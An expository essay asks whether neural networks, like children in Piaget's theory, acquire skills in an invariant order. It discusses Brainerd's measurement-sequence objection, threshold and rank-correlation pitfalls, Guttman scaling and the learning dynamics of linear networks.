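# Whether neural networks pass through the same stages in the same order

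## Piaget's requirement of a fixed order, and what it means for a neural network

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described the growth of children's thinking as a series of four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, infants know things by perceiving and handling them. In the preoperational stage, preschool children can think of absent things but often reason about them wrongly. In the concrete-operational stage, schoolchildren reason soundly about concrete things. In the formal-operational stage, from about eleven or twelve, they begin to reason about hypotheses as well. Researchers similarly divide a neural network's training into stages, calling a period a stage when a distinct behaviour or internal structure forms in it.

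Piaget held that his stages were more than convenient divisions of a gradual process, and his minimum requirement for a set of stages was a constant order. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes an example Piaget gave in 1960, which compares children in Geneva with the children in New Guinea whom the anthropologist Margaret Mead studied. One group might grasp Euclidean geometry (lengths, angles, straight lines) much later than the other, and Piaget thought this difference in age mattered little. But he wrote that "one could not speak of stage" unless the Euclidean notions came after the topological ones, such as whether one thing touches or encloses another, in every environment.

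Under this requirement, which psychologists call invariant sequence, all learners pass through a set of stages in the same order, though at different speeds. A child who understands enclosure but never gets as far as angles has stopped early, which the requirement allows. It would be violated by a reversal, in which a learner shows two stages or skills in the opposite order to other learners, or by a skipped stage, in which a learner reaches later stages without ever showing an earlier one.

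Brainerd also cautions that an observer who has already sorted children into stages cannot use the order of the stages as evidence that they exist, because the sorting assumed that they do. The observer has to measure particular behaviours separately and see whether they emerge in the predicted order whatever the environment. The same caution applies to networks.

Besides invariant sequence, Brainerd lists four other criteria that Piaget had for stages. Cognitive structure means that each stage must have its own underlying structures, which Piaget usually wrote as algebra. Integration means that the abilities of one stage become parts of the abilities of the next. Consolidation means that a child completes the abilities of one stage while preparing those of the next. Equilibration means that the stages are periods of temporary balance, each more stable than the last.

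Brainerd argued that integration and consolidation make the same predictions as invariant sequence and fail for the same reason. Of the five criteria, he thought only equilibration could persuade a careful sceptic. It seems to imply that change comes in spurts separated by quiet periods, and spurts suggest that the skills that arrive together have a common cause. But the data on children went against equilibration, since the skills of a stage emerged gradually over years. Even if a learner did advance in spurts, the spurts could come in any order.

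### Orders that could not have been otherwise

If nothing in the environment can alter a sequence, people naturally suppose that heredity controls it through a timetable of brain maturation. Brainerd thought this supposition explained why a fixed order had impressed so many people. He quotes J. M. Tanner, a researcher on physical growth, who saw the constant order as a powerful argument for mental stages and for "their neurological bases".

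Brainerd objected that some orders need no cause in the brain, because no other order is possible. For example, multiplying whole numbers means adding the same number repeatedly. In a large group of schoolchildren, some will be able to do both, some neither, and some will add but not multiply. If any seem able to multiply but not add, something is wrong with the tests. He called such an order a measurement sequence. The later behaviour, B, consists of the earlier one, A, plus something else, so any valid test of B also tests A. If *t*(A) and *t*(B) are the times at which a learner first has each, then *t*(A) ≤ *t*(B) for every learner who ever acquires B, and no survey of children could show otherwise. Psychologists still have to explain how children learn to multiply, but not why they don't learn to multiply before they can add.

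On Brainerd's reading, much of Piaget's evidence consists of sequences in which each step requires the one before it. In Piaget's first stage of number, children cannot pair off the members of two sets. In the second they can, but they lose track of the pairing when the experimenter disturbs the display, and in the third they keep it in mind. A child cannot keep a pairing in mind without being able to make it. John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill had already made the same point about formal operations, which take the products of concrete operations as their material. Brainerd did not claim that every Piagetian sequence was like this, but because some are, he concluded that an invariant order cannot by itself establish that stages exist. If it could, learning the alphabet before learning to write would also be evidence of cognitive stages.

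A fixed order of stages can follow from how the stages are defined, and neural networks offer clearer examples of this than arithmetic does. Suppose a researcher defines one stage as 50 per cent accuracy on a test and the next as 90 per cent accuracy on the same test. No network can reach 90 per cent before it reaches 50 per cent, whatever its data or starting weights, so finding the same order in a thousand networks would not be evidence about how networks learn.

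### The replies

Several of the commentaries printed with Brainerd's article denied that logic fixed the order in his examples. Thomas Berndt pointed out that a child who memorised the multiplication tables might multiply before learning to add. Joseph Scandura, who shared many of Brainerd's doubts about Piaget, described a way to multiply any two whole numbers using only counting. To find 3 × 2, a child lays out a grid three wide and two deep and counts the cells. Scandura argued that procedures can contain one another but tasks cannot, and that if one procedure solves a class of tasks, infinitely many others do too. Whether an order is a measurement sequence therefore depends on how the learner does the tasks, which the description of the tasks does not specify.

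Ellen Markman took up another of Brainerd's examples. Children understand that squashing a ball of clay doesn't change its amount before they understand that it doesn't change its weight. Brainerd had attributed this order to the pan balance, which children must understand only for the weight test. Markman imagined children who learned in the opposite order, seeing on the balance that the weight was unchanged and inferring that the amount was unchanged too. She conceded that real children do not do this, but the story is coherent, so the order is an empirical fact about children. Flavell, whose earlier work Brainerd had cited in support, suspected that if the order had turned out reversed, someone would have found a proof that the reversed order was necessary.

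Kurt Fischer's laboratory found that preschool children managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before they managed one with two, and that a classification task that included a simpler one developed at virtually the same time as the simpler one. His group had predicted both findings from its analysis of the skills involved. These are only two findings, from one laboratory with a theory to advance, but they are the kind of evidence that would count against an "obvious" measurement sequence. Brainerd's definition always allows him to blame a reversal on a faulty test, but the more often he has to do so, the less his definition has to do with how children develop.

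Other commentators accepted that the later skill contains the earlier one and asked about the time between them. Marcel Kinsbourne observed that a child has to be four feet tall before being five feet tall, yet measuring children teaches us more than how to measure. If the later skill were only the earlier one plus some information, an adult could supply the information and the child would advance at once, but in Kinsbourne's view no amount of teaching has this effect. Kathleen Gibson, an anatomist, proposed a test based on this idea. Anyone who wants to show that maturation plays no part in a measurement sequence must show that the second behaviour can follow the first without delay. Berndt and Juan Pascual-Leone noted that the two skills might also arrive together, which would count against separate stages even if Brainerd is right that the order cannot reverse.

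Brainerd also had supporters. Ted Rosenthal remarked that children learn to crawl, then walk, then ride a bicycle, then dance, and that we can explain this order without assuming maturation.

The objection still holds in a narrower form. Berndt was right that the existence of some measurement sequences does not discredit an order that is not a measurement sequence. The criterion becomes unworkable only if every order is one. But Brainerd was also right that an invariant order proves little until someone has shown that it is not a measurement sequence. Researchers therefore need to examine each claimed order separately and ask, following Scandura, whether the particular learner uses the earlier skill when performing the later one. The evidence is indirect for a child, but with a network researchers can at least try to find out by disabling the parts that do the earlier task and checking whether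 the later task fails.

Mounoud, at Piaget's own university in Geneva, gave a later answer in 1986 in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*. He objected that Brainerd had argued about Piaget's criteria without asking what led Piaget to pose the problem as he did, but he did not address the measurement objection. He argued that the criteria were already present in the premises of Piaget's theory and might not be the right ones to start from. His own proposal keeps an invariant sequence but has it repeat inside each stage. New ways of coding experience appear at birth, at about two years and at about ten, each opening a stage. Within every stage the child moves from separate pieces to a rigid whole, then to a whole that he or she can take apart. Four- and five-year-olds, for example, treat a simple tool as a string of pieces, each with its own job, such as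 reaching or hooking. At seven or eight they define the tool as a whole, and its parts matter only through their relations to one another. Mounoud finds a similar change at about six in how children divide words and sentences, and a counterpart in infants' reaching at around six to eight months.

Mounoud is firm that the environment does not set the order of the stages, though it can speed up or slow down the neural maturation behind them and supplies the contents that the child learns. Some of the evidence he discusses fits poorly with this claim. Portuguese adults who had never learned to read did about as well at dividing words into single sounds as Belgian children after three months of primary school, and adults who could read did better. Mounoud holds that an underlying capacity matures by itself and shows only when a task such as reading requires it. He may be right, but this makes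 the order hard to test, because a defender can explain any missing step by saying that the learner never faced a task that required it.

### How well the order holds among children

Piaget's criterion refers to all environments, so testing it requires evidence from many. The commentaries on Brainerd contain a little such evidence. Sue Taylor Parker, an anthropologist, cited then-unpublished work by De Avila and Pulos, who tested 10,000 children of various cultural backgrounds in North America, with familiar materials and with testers who spoke each child's language. The children acquired the same abilities in the same sequence, through formal operations. Nyiti's study of Meru children in Tanzania gave similar results. Parker nevertheless called the cross-cultural data as a whole inadequate and inconsistent.

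Stopping early, which the criterion permits, seems to be common. Drawing on Pierre Dasen's 1972 summary of cross-cultural research, Herman Epstein reported that even in developed countries fewer than half of adults show formal operations, and some do not show concrete operations either. Epstein also described a study by Webb of children aged six to eleven with IQs of 160. None of them showed formal operations until close to eleven, but they then reached a mature level within months, while children of normal IQ took a year or more. None of this contradicts a fixed order, but Dasen's summary doesn't show which stage would have come next for the adults who stopped early, and Webb's results concern only the speed of development.

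In a commentary on Brainerd, Fischer identifies a weakness in much of the evidence on sequence. The typical study tested children of different ages and compared the average ages at which they passed each task. These averages can follow the predicted order even when many individual children do not. A rigorous test has to examine each child's own pattern of passes and failures, or follow the same children over time, as researchers later did for Kohlberg's stages of moral judgement. Fischer reports that many such tests had failed to confirm Piaget's sequences.

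A fixed order is easier to test for in networks than in children. A researcher can test the same network thousands of times during training without the tests affecting it, and can then retrain it from the start with one thing changed.

### What training consists of

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its weights, and training changes nothing else. At the start the weights are random. The training program feeds a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct ones. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the step is

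*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − η ∇*L*(*w*(*t*))

Here *w*(*t*) stands for all the weights after *t* steps, and *L* for the loss on the current batch. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

A run is one complete training of a network. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. A second run with the same seed, data and settings should repeat the first, apart from small differences that the hardware can introduce. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. The onset of a skill or structure is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold, so a claim about the order of stages is a claim about the order of onsets. A network's architecture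 is the set of operations it contains and the way they connect. A network's size is the number of weights it has.

Nothing in the formula corresponds to the maturation of a brain. The closest equivalent is the learning rate, which researchers often lower on a fixed schedule. In the old dispute, Edith Neimark complained that Brainerd allowed only two explanations of an invariant order, a maturational timetable or an artefact of measurement. A network shows how there could be others. If skills appear in the same order from run to run, and the later skill does not simply contain the earlier one, the order must come from one or more of the data, the architecture, the starting weights and the rule for changing them.

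### What can differ between runs

Researchers can vary any of these while holding the rest still. The table sets each variation beside the nearest difference among living learners.

| What the researcher changes | What that means | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random numbers from which training begins | Two children in one household |
| Data order | The order in which the network receives a fixed set of examples | The same experiences on different days |
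| Curriculum | A data order that someone chooses on purpose, such as easy examples before hard ones | Two schools that teach one syllabus in different orders |
| Task distribution | The range of tasks that supply the examples, and how often each comes up | Two cultures, such as Geneva and New Guinea |
| Architecture | The plan of the network | Two species |
| Size | The number of weights in a network of the same general plan | None that fits well |

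Of the ways two networks can differ, only a difference in starting weights resembles a difference between children. Differences in data order, curriculum and task distribution are differences of environment, which can be trivial or drastic. Differences in architecture go beyond anything Piaget had in mind and are more like differences between species. In her commentary on Brainerd, Parker compared monkeys, apes and human infants and concluded that each species reaches its own level, but nobody thought Piaget was refuted if a macaque failed to develop like a child. Size is harder to classify. A child's brain grows during development, whereas a network usually keeps the same number of weights throughout training, so small and large networks are not younger and older versions of one learner.

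The comparison is loose in other ways too. Random weights are a poor model of a newborn brain, which evolution has shaped. Networks trained on identical examples also have more uniform experience than any pair of twins. Changing the random seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so a study "across seeds" mixes a difference between learners with a slight difference between environments, unless the researchers control the two separately.

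Finding the same order of stages across a hundred random seeds is something like finding it in a hundred children from one household. This agreement is useful because a stage that comes and goes with the seed can hardly be a stage of anything but that run. Piaget also required the order to be the same in Geneva and in New Guinea. For a network, this means the order must hold under different task distributions, and presumably under different curricula as well. Whether it must also hold across architectures and sizes depends on how much the researcher claims. A description of one family of networks need not hold for others, but a claim about how learning proceeds in general must. A report that networks "pass through stages" is therefore unclear until its author specifies which of these variations the order must hold across.

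## How to test whether two training runs follow the same order

To compare the order of stages in two training runs, researchers first have to find when each stage starts in each run. The kind of threshold they choose for this can by itself reverse the order.

### When a skill counts as learned

An absolute threshold is a fixed score that applies to every run. If the threshold is 0.5, a skill's onset is the first checkpoint at which the network gets at least half the test questions right. A relative threshold is a fraction of the run's own best score. If the fraction is one half and the best score is 0.6, the onset is the first checkpoint at which the network scores at least 0.3.

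Suppose a network's score on skill X rises linearly from 0, reaches 0.6 at step 10, and stays there. Its score on skill Y rises linearly from 0 and reaches 1.0 at step 14.

| Skill | Best score | Step at which it reaches 0.5 | Step at which it reaches half its best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Y | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |

Y comes first at every absolute threshold because its score is higher than X's throughout training. X comes first at every relative threshold because its score finishes rising in 10 steps, while Y's takes 14. An absolute threshold marks when the network can do a task to a given standard, while a relative threshold marks when it has made a given share of its eventual progress on that task.

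Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks through the training of several language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text. They prefer absolute thresholds to relative ones because a weak model can reach half of its own best score early on without being able to do the task. The order was much more similar across their models under absolute thresholds than under relative ones.

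Nobody can apply a relative threshold until training has ended, because the best score may also change late in the run. Suppose the score on X stayed at 0.6 for a thousand steps and then rose to 1.0. Half its best score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which would move its onset from step 5 to step 8.3 and put Y first, even though the early part of the run hadn't changed.

Absolute thresholds can also mislead. A network that guesses on a true-or-false test scores about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would count the skill as learned before the network had learned anything. Even above chance, a score of 0.8 on a multiple-choice test is hardly the same achievement as 0.8 on spelling words backwards. It is better to repeat the comparison at several thresholds, as Liu and colleagues did, and see which pairs of skills keep their order. If two skills change places when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.8,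 their order depends on the researcher's choice of threshold as well as on the network.

### Rank correlation

Researchers usually compare two lists of onsets with a rank correlation. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and for unrelated orders it is close to 0. Spearman's version uses each skill's rank in the two runs. If *d* is the difference between a skill's two ranks and there are *n* skills with no ties, then

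ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's version takes the skills two at a time. If *C* is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same order and *D* is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Suppose one run learns five skills in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another learns B before A but otherwise follows the same order. A and B have each moved one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. One of the ten pairs has reversed, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Piaget's criterion rules out any such reversal, yet most researchers would call a correlation of 0.9 excellent agreement. A reversal is even harder to see with more skills, since one swap of neighbours among 91 skills leaves Spearman's correlation above 0.9999.

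A widely used scale of five tasks, which measures how well children understand other people's minds, has produced a result close to the five-skill example. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and reported both a common sequence and cultural differences. According to *The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing*, the English-speaking children first grasped that people can hold different beliefs, while the Chinese children first grasped that a person can be ignorant of something. If the other three tasks kept their places, Spearman's correlation between the two groups is 0.9. A psychologist interested in general resemblance can fairly call this a common sequence, but the reversal of two tasks means that the order is not invariant.

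Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret than Spearman's because, when there are no ties, (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that reversed. Spearman's squares the differences in rank, so a single skill that moves a long way has a large effect. If E moves from last place to first and the other four skills keep their order, ρ falls to 0 while τ is still 0.2. Neither figure identifies the pairs that reversed, so a researcher should list them as well. The list may reveal a partial order, in which some pairs always come in the same order and the rest can vary.

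Liu and colleagues' hypothesis of a stable order requires the correlation between two models to be significantly higher than chance. Two orders can meet that standard while disagreeing about many pairs, because a significant correlation rules out only the possibility that the orders are unrelated.

Some studies correlate scores instead of onsets. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) used 67 tests of English grammar, each made of 1,000 pairs of sentences, one correct and one containing an error. A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. They correlated one model's 67 scores with another's at matched points in training. A high correlation means the two models do poorly on the same tests at that point, which is good evidence of similarity but doesn't show when either model learned a skill.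 The correlation depends mostly on the wide gaps between easy and hard tests, so two tests with nearly equal scores could swap ranks without much effect on it.

Correlating scores also requires researchers to decide which moments in two runs correspond. Choshen and colleagues matched models of different sizes by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They could not match one architecture this way, because perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. Comparing the order in which skills appear avoids this problem, because a run can go twice as fast as another, or speed up and slow down, without changing which skill came first.

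### Guttman scaling

Psychologists have used a different test of order since the middle of the twentieth century. In Louis Guttman's method, many people attempt the same tasks once, and the researcher ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest. If the skills form a cumulative sequence, each person passes every task up to some point and fails every task after it, so their total score shows which tasks they passed. An early study, *Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child*, applied the method to children's understanding of money, testing whether they could name coins, judge which money is worth more, and make change.

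Real data seldom fit perfectly, so researchers calculate a coefficient of reproducibility. Douglas Coleman gives the formula in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*:

*R* = 1 − errors / total responses

An error is a pass or failure that doesn't fit the person's place on the scale. By convention, *R* should be at least 0.90.

Ellis, Lewington and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children*, tested 86 infants aged 14 to 34 months on a scale of four steps. At the lowest step, the infant hands an adult something the adult cannot reach. At the second, the infant follows a pointing finger to a hidden toy or completes an action that the adult has tried and failed to do. At the third, the infant follows the adult's gaze to a toy or works with the adult to get one out of a tube. At the highest, the infant and adult bounce an object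 together on a small trampoline. Of the 86 infants, 73 fitted the sequence exactly, and the coefficient was 0.96.

This is a lenient standard. The 86 infants gave 344 responses in total, so a coefficient of 0.90 allows 34 errors. If each error came from a different infant, 34 infants, or about two in five, could have departed from the sequence and the tasks would still have passed as a scale.

The coefficient can also be high when the tasks have nothing to do with one another. If nearly every child passes a task, a psychologist who predicts a pass for everyone will seldom be wrong. Researchers therefore calculate a second figure, the index of consistency:

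*I* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

Here *R*₀ is the reproducibility expected from unrelated tasks with the same pass rates. The usual minimum for *I* is 0.5, which is what Ellis and colleagues obtained. Their two figures give an *R*₀ of about 0.92, so four unrelated tasks with these pass rates would have met the 0.90 standard without any sequence. The infants' reproducibility was higher, but only halfway between that of unrelated tasks and that of a perfect scale.

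Ellis and colleagues also removed possible reversals in two ways before they calculated anything. First, they dropped a task that required infants to remember which toys an adult had already played with. They had expected infants to pass it at about 14 months, but only 36 per cent of the sample did, and they suspected that the infants had handed over their favourite toys instead. Second, they merged tasks of similar difficulty, so that an infant who passed either task of a pair passed the step. Both decisions are reasonable for building a practical scale. In a test of invariance, however, the task that turns up out of place is the most important one to explain, and merging two tasks hides any reversal between them.

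Guttman scaling avoids the problem Fischer raised with studies that compare average ages, because it is based on each child's passes and failures. It can also reveal groups that follow different orders. Ellis and colleagues describe earlier work by Peterson and others in which autistic children passed a test of hidden emotion before tests of false belief, the opposite of the usual order.

For networks, the method suits a collection of finished models with one test result for each. Researchers who have checkpoints can see the order directly, so they need the method less. Treating each checkpoint in the formula as a separate child would be a mistake, because an early checkpoint fails every task and a late one may pass every task, and both patterns fit any order perfectly. A network can also lose a skill it has learned. A single test would then show a break in the sequence even if the skills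 had first appeared in the expected order.

### False agreement and false disagreement

Two runs can appear to agree only because the researchers saved too few checkpoints. Suppose one network learns skill X at step 1,100 and skill Y at step 1,900, another learns them in the reverse order, and both runs save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In both runs, X and Y first appear in the checkpoint at step 2,000, so the checkpoints don't show that the order differed. Saving too rarely can also make runs appear to disagree. If two skills form a few steps apart in both runs, a checkpoint may fall between them in one run but not in the other, so only one run shows which skill came first.

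Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints from each model for their 91 tasks. Even if the onsets were spread as evenly as possible over 20 checkpoints, with one more place for tasks the model never learned, 154 of the 4,095 pairs would tie, and in practice there are likely to be more ties because onsets bunch together. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that each component of a combined task, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters, emerges no later than the combination. A tie counts as a success, so the hypothesis is easier to satisfy with fewer checkpoints.

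Skills that a network never learns cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues place them all together after the last checkpoint, which can greatly exaggerate agreement between runs. For example, two runs tested on ten skills might learn the same five in exactly opposite orders and never learn the other five. If the unlearned skills tie for last place, Spearman's correlation is 0.72, and Kendall's, in the version that corrects for ties, is 0.43.

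Placing unlearned skills last can also disguise a skipped stage. If a run learns A and C but never B, listing B last makes the skip look like a reversal, as if the network had learned B after C.

Chance also causes errors, especially on short tests. Two of Liu and colleagues' tasks have only ten questions, and one has five. A network with a true accuracy of 60 per cent will score 8 or more out of 10 about one time in six. If its scores vary independently between checkpoints, it has about a 60 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five checkpoints. Because the onset is the first checkpoint past the threshold, a single lucky score is enough to make the measured onset too early.

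Noise of this kind can make runs seem to follow the same order, as well as scramble the order. Lucky scores are more common on short tests than on long ones, so if researchers give every run the same mixture of short and long tests, the skills with short tests will tend to appear to emerge early in all of them. Researchers can reduce this bias by using longer tests, or by requiring the network to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row, as Liu and colleagues did with three. They can also retest a saved checkpoint with new questions.

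Differences in difficulty cause the false agreement that is hardest to exclude. Two networks may both learn to add one-digit numbers before six-digit numbers, but so would almost anything else that learns arithmetic. The reverse order is possible, unlike in a measurement sequence, but it would be so unusual that we learn little about neural networks in particular when we don't see it.

Ellis and colleagues' argument about a second group, of 21 autistic children, has this problem. The tasks had the same order of difficulty for the group as a whole as they had for the infants. Six tasks with two pairs tied in difficulty can be ordered in 180 ways, so the researchers put the probability of a chance match at 1 in 180. That figure is right only if all 180 orders were equally likely beforehand. But hardly anyone would have expected a child to keep up a trampoline game with an adult before being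 able to hand over a dropped pen, so the match is less surprising than a 1 in 180 chance would be.

A better way to measure the effect of difficulty is to give the same tests to a different kind of learner. Choshen and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which has no neural network and predicts each word from counts of word sequences in its training text. Neural language models resembled one another most when their average scores were about equal. The 5-gram model did not follow this pattern, and it did not closely resemble a neural network even when their average scores were equal. The difficulty of the grammar tests evidently does not make every learner follow the same order. However, a 5-gram model considers only the four words before the one it is predicting, so no amount of text would let it learn rules that connect more distant words. A stronger comparison would use a learner that could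 eventually pass all the tests by other means.

### Stages numbered by their position

So far we have assumed that researchers can recognise the same stage in two runs. Sometimes they identify stages by the shape of a curve. For example, if the loss falls quickly, levels out and falls again, they may call the two falls stage 1 and stage 2.

Suppose one network learns which words are common during the first fall in its curve and learns to copy repeated phrases during the second, while another network learns the same two things in the opposite order. Both curves have two falls, and stage 1 comes before stage 2 in both runs because the stages are numbered by when they occur. This numbering therefore can't show that the order differs. It also can't show that a network skipped a stage. If a third network skips the middle one of three stages, its last stage is the second on the curve, and the researcher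 numbers it 2.

Numbering stages by their position in a run is an extreme case of the circular reasoning that Brainerd warned against. Automatic methods don't prevent this by themselves. Some researchers use hidden Markov models, which sort a run's checkpoints into a few unobserved states, but "state 3" in one run is the same as "state 3" in another only if something other than the number connects them.

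Researchers therefore need to define each stage by its content. This can be a behaviour, such as passing a particular test, an internal structure that they can find and disable, or a resemblance to a simpler model. Choshen and colleagues compared checkpoints of a small language model with one model that ignored word order and another that ignored both word order and all but the last five words. If a checkpoint passes and fails the same grammar tests as the model that ignores word order, the researcher has grounds for identifying its stage, wherever it falls on the curve. With stages defined this way, a later run could still show them in a different order.

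### What a strong test needs

Researchers should define the stages and predict their order before they look at the runs that will test it. *A study of the development of the concept of quantity* did this for eleven of Piaget's tasks, from adding and subtracting objects to calculating a volume. For networks, researchers can look for stages in a few trial runs, fix the definitions and thresholds, and then train new networks to test the prediction.

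Research on children's motor development is a good model for the rest of the design. The World Health Organization's *WHO Motor Development Study* followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Fieldworkers visited each child every month in the first year and every two months in the second, looking for six milestones such as sitting without support, crawling on hands and knees, and walking. About 90 per cent of the children reached five of the milestones in a common sequence, and 4.3 per cent, or about 35 children, were never seen to crawl on hands and knees. Counting children reveals exceptions that average ages would have hidden. A strong study of networks would likewise report how many runs reversed each pair of stages and how many skipped a stage. It would count these separately from runs that stopped early and pairs of stages that tied.

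The number of runs limits what such counts can establish. If five runs show no reversal of two stages, the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a hundred runs show none, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. Comparing every run with every other can overstate the evidence, because ten runs give 45 comparisons but the comparisons all draw on the same ten runs. A laboratory can train a small network hundreds of times with different seeds, but hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model that many times.

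## What theory predicts about the order of learning

For some very simple networks, researchers can derive the order of learning from the training rule, and so predict whether that order should stay the same when the random seed changes.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

The clearest derivation concerns a linear network with two layers of weights. It multiplies the input *x* by one table of weights and the result by a second, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. A single table could compute anything this network can, so the network is useless for hard problems. But two layers learn quite differently from one, and *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

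Suppose the network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern in the data separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and a third trees from flowers. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into components like these. Each component has a strength, *s*, which is larger if it accounts for more of the data. The animal–plant component is stronger than the bird–fish component because it involves all four items.

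In effect, each component passes through one weight in the first layer, *p*, and one in the second, *q*. The network's version of the component has strength *a* = *pq*, and training should bring *a* up to *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*) and τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

where τ sets the unit of time and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If *p* and *q* start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

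τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

While *a* is tiny, it grows slowly, because each layer learns only in proportion to what the other passes on. The growth is exponential, at a rate of 2*s*/τ, until *a* approaches *s* and levels off. Starting from *a*₀, the component is half learned at

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

| Strength *s* | Starting value *a*₀ | Time at which *a* reaches *s*/2 |
|---|---|---|
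| 3 | 0.001 | 1.33τ |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.74τ |

When all components start at the same small value, the network learns the strongest one first. In the last row, the component of strength 2 starts at a larger value than the component of strength 3, and the network learns it first. Half of the final value is a relative threshold, but an absolute threshold of 0.5 gives the same order for these four cases.

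To be learned as early as a component of strength 3 that starts at 0.001, a component of strength 2 must start at about 0.0096, nearly ten times higher. If the stronger component starts at one millionth, the weaker one must start nearly a hundred times higher. The random starting values of different components rarely differ by that much in a network with many hidden units, so the data determine the order more completely as the starting weights get smaller. But when strengths are nearly equal, a small difference in starting values can change the order. A component of strength 2.9 can be learned before one of strength 3 that starts at 0.001 if it starts only about 26 per cent higher, and a new random seed could easily produce that difference.

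This order comes from the strengths of the patterns and the rule for changing the weights. It isn't a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense, because each component follows its own equation, and a network could learn to tell birds from fish without being able to tell animals from plants.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the components start separate, so that they don't compete for the same hidden units. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that began from small random weights, the components did compete, which delayed learning, but the formula remained a reasonable approximation. A network with a mildly nonlinear response, the tanh function, also behaved much like the linear one, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

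Extra layers weaken the result. With three layers of weights, the equation becomes τ d*a*/d*t* = 3*a*^(4/3)(*s* − *a*). If the components still don't interact, a component of strength 2 can now be learned before one of strength 3 if its starting value is about 3.4 times as large. Once the starting values are very small, shrinking them further hardly raises this ratio, so small starting weights no longer guarantee that the data alone determine the order.

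A network with only one layer of weights does not learn in stages. Starting from zero, every component reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, whatever that strength is. An absolute threshold of 0.5 would still produce an order, with *s* = 3 passing it at 0.18τ and *s* = 1 at 0.69τ, but only because the curves rise to different heights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the two-layer result to how children learn categories. They generated data from a branching tree, like an evolutionary tree, and showed that the broadest distinctions have the greatest strengths. A linear network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and children also generally learn broad distinctions first. The network also temporarily makes a mistake similar to one children make. Partway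 through training, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, because it learns what animals have in common before it has fully separated fish from birds.

The progression they called inevitable is guaranteed only when the distinctions in the data have the right relative strengths. They also constructed data in which middle-level categories, such as birds, differ so sharply from one another that the middle-level distinctions are the strongest, and the network learns those first. The same network with the same starting weights can therefore follow either order, depending on the data it is trained on.

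### From plateau to plateau

At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss can still fall in some direction. A two-layer network whose weights are all zero is at a saddle point, because each layer's zero weights make the other layer's gradient zero. A network with tiny weights starts nearby and moves away slowly, so the loss plateaus. The loss then drops as the strongest component grows, and the network approaches a second saddle, where it has learned only that component. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

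Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the idea to many other architectures. They count the units a network effectively uses. A unit may be a hidden neuron, a filter in an image network, or an attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that combine information from different positions in the input. They proved that wherever a small network can come to rest, a larger network of the same kind has a matching resting point. They also found paths between these resting points on which the larger network behaves like a smaller one. If training stays close to these paths, the network uses one effective unit, then two, then three.

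A count of this kind can hardly show a reversal. A network that begins with no effective units may jump straight to three, but it won't use three before one unless it later discards some. To find a reversal, researchers have to look at what each new unit does.

What separates the stages depends on the architecture. In a linear network, all the hidden units grow together along the strongest component, and the differences in strength between components create the plateaus. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention called linear attention, the cause is a race between units. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the race with the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², whose solution is

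*v*(*t*) = 1/(1/*v*₀ − *t*)

If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the twofold difference between them grows to about a hundredfold by *t* = 99, when the first reaches 1 and the second is only at about 0.0099.

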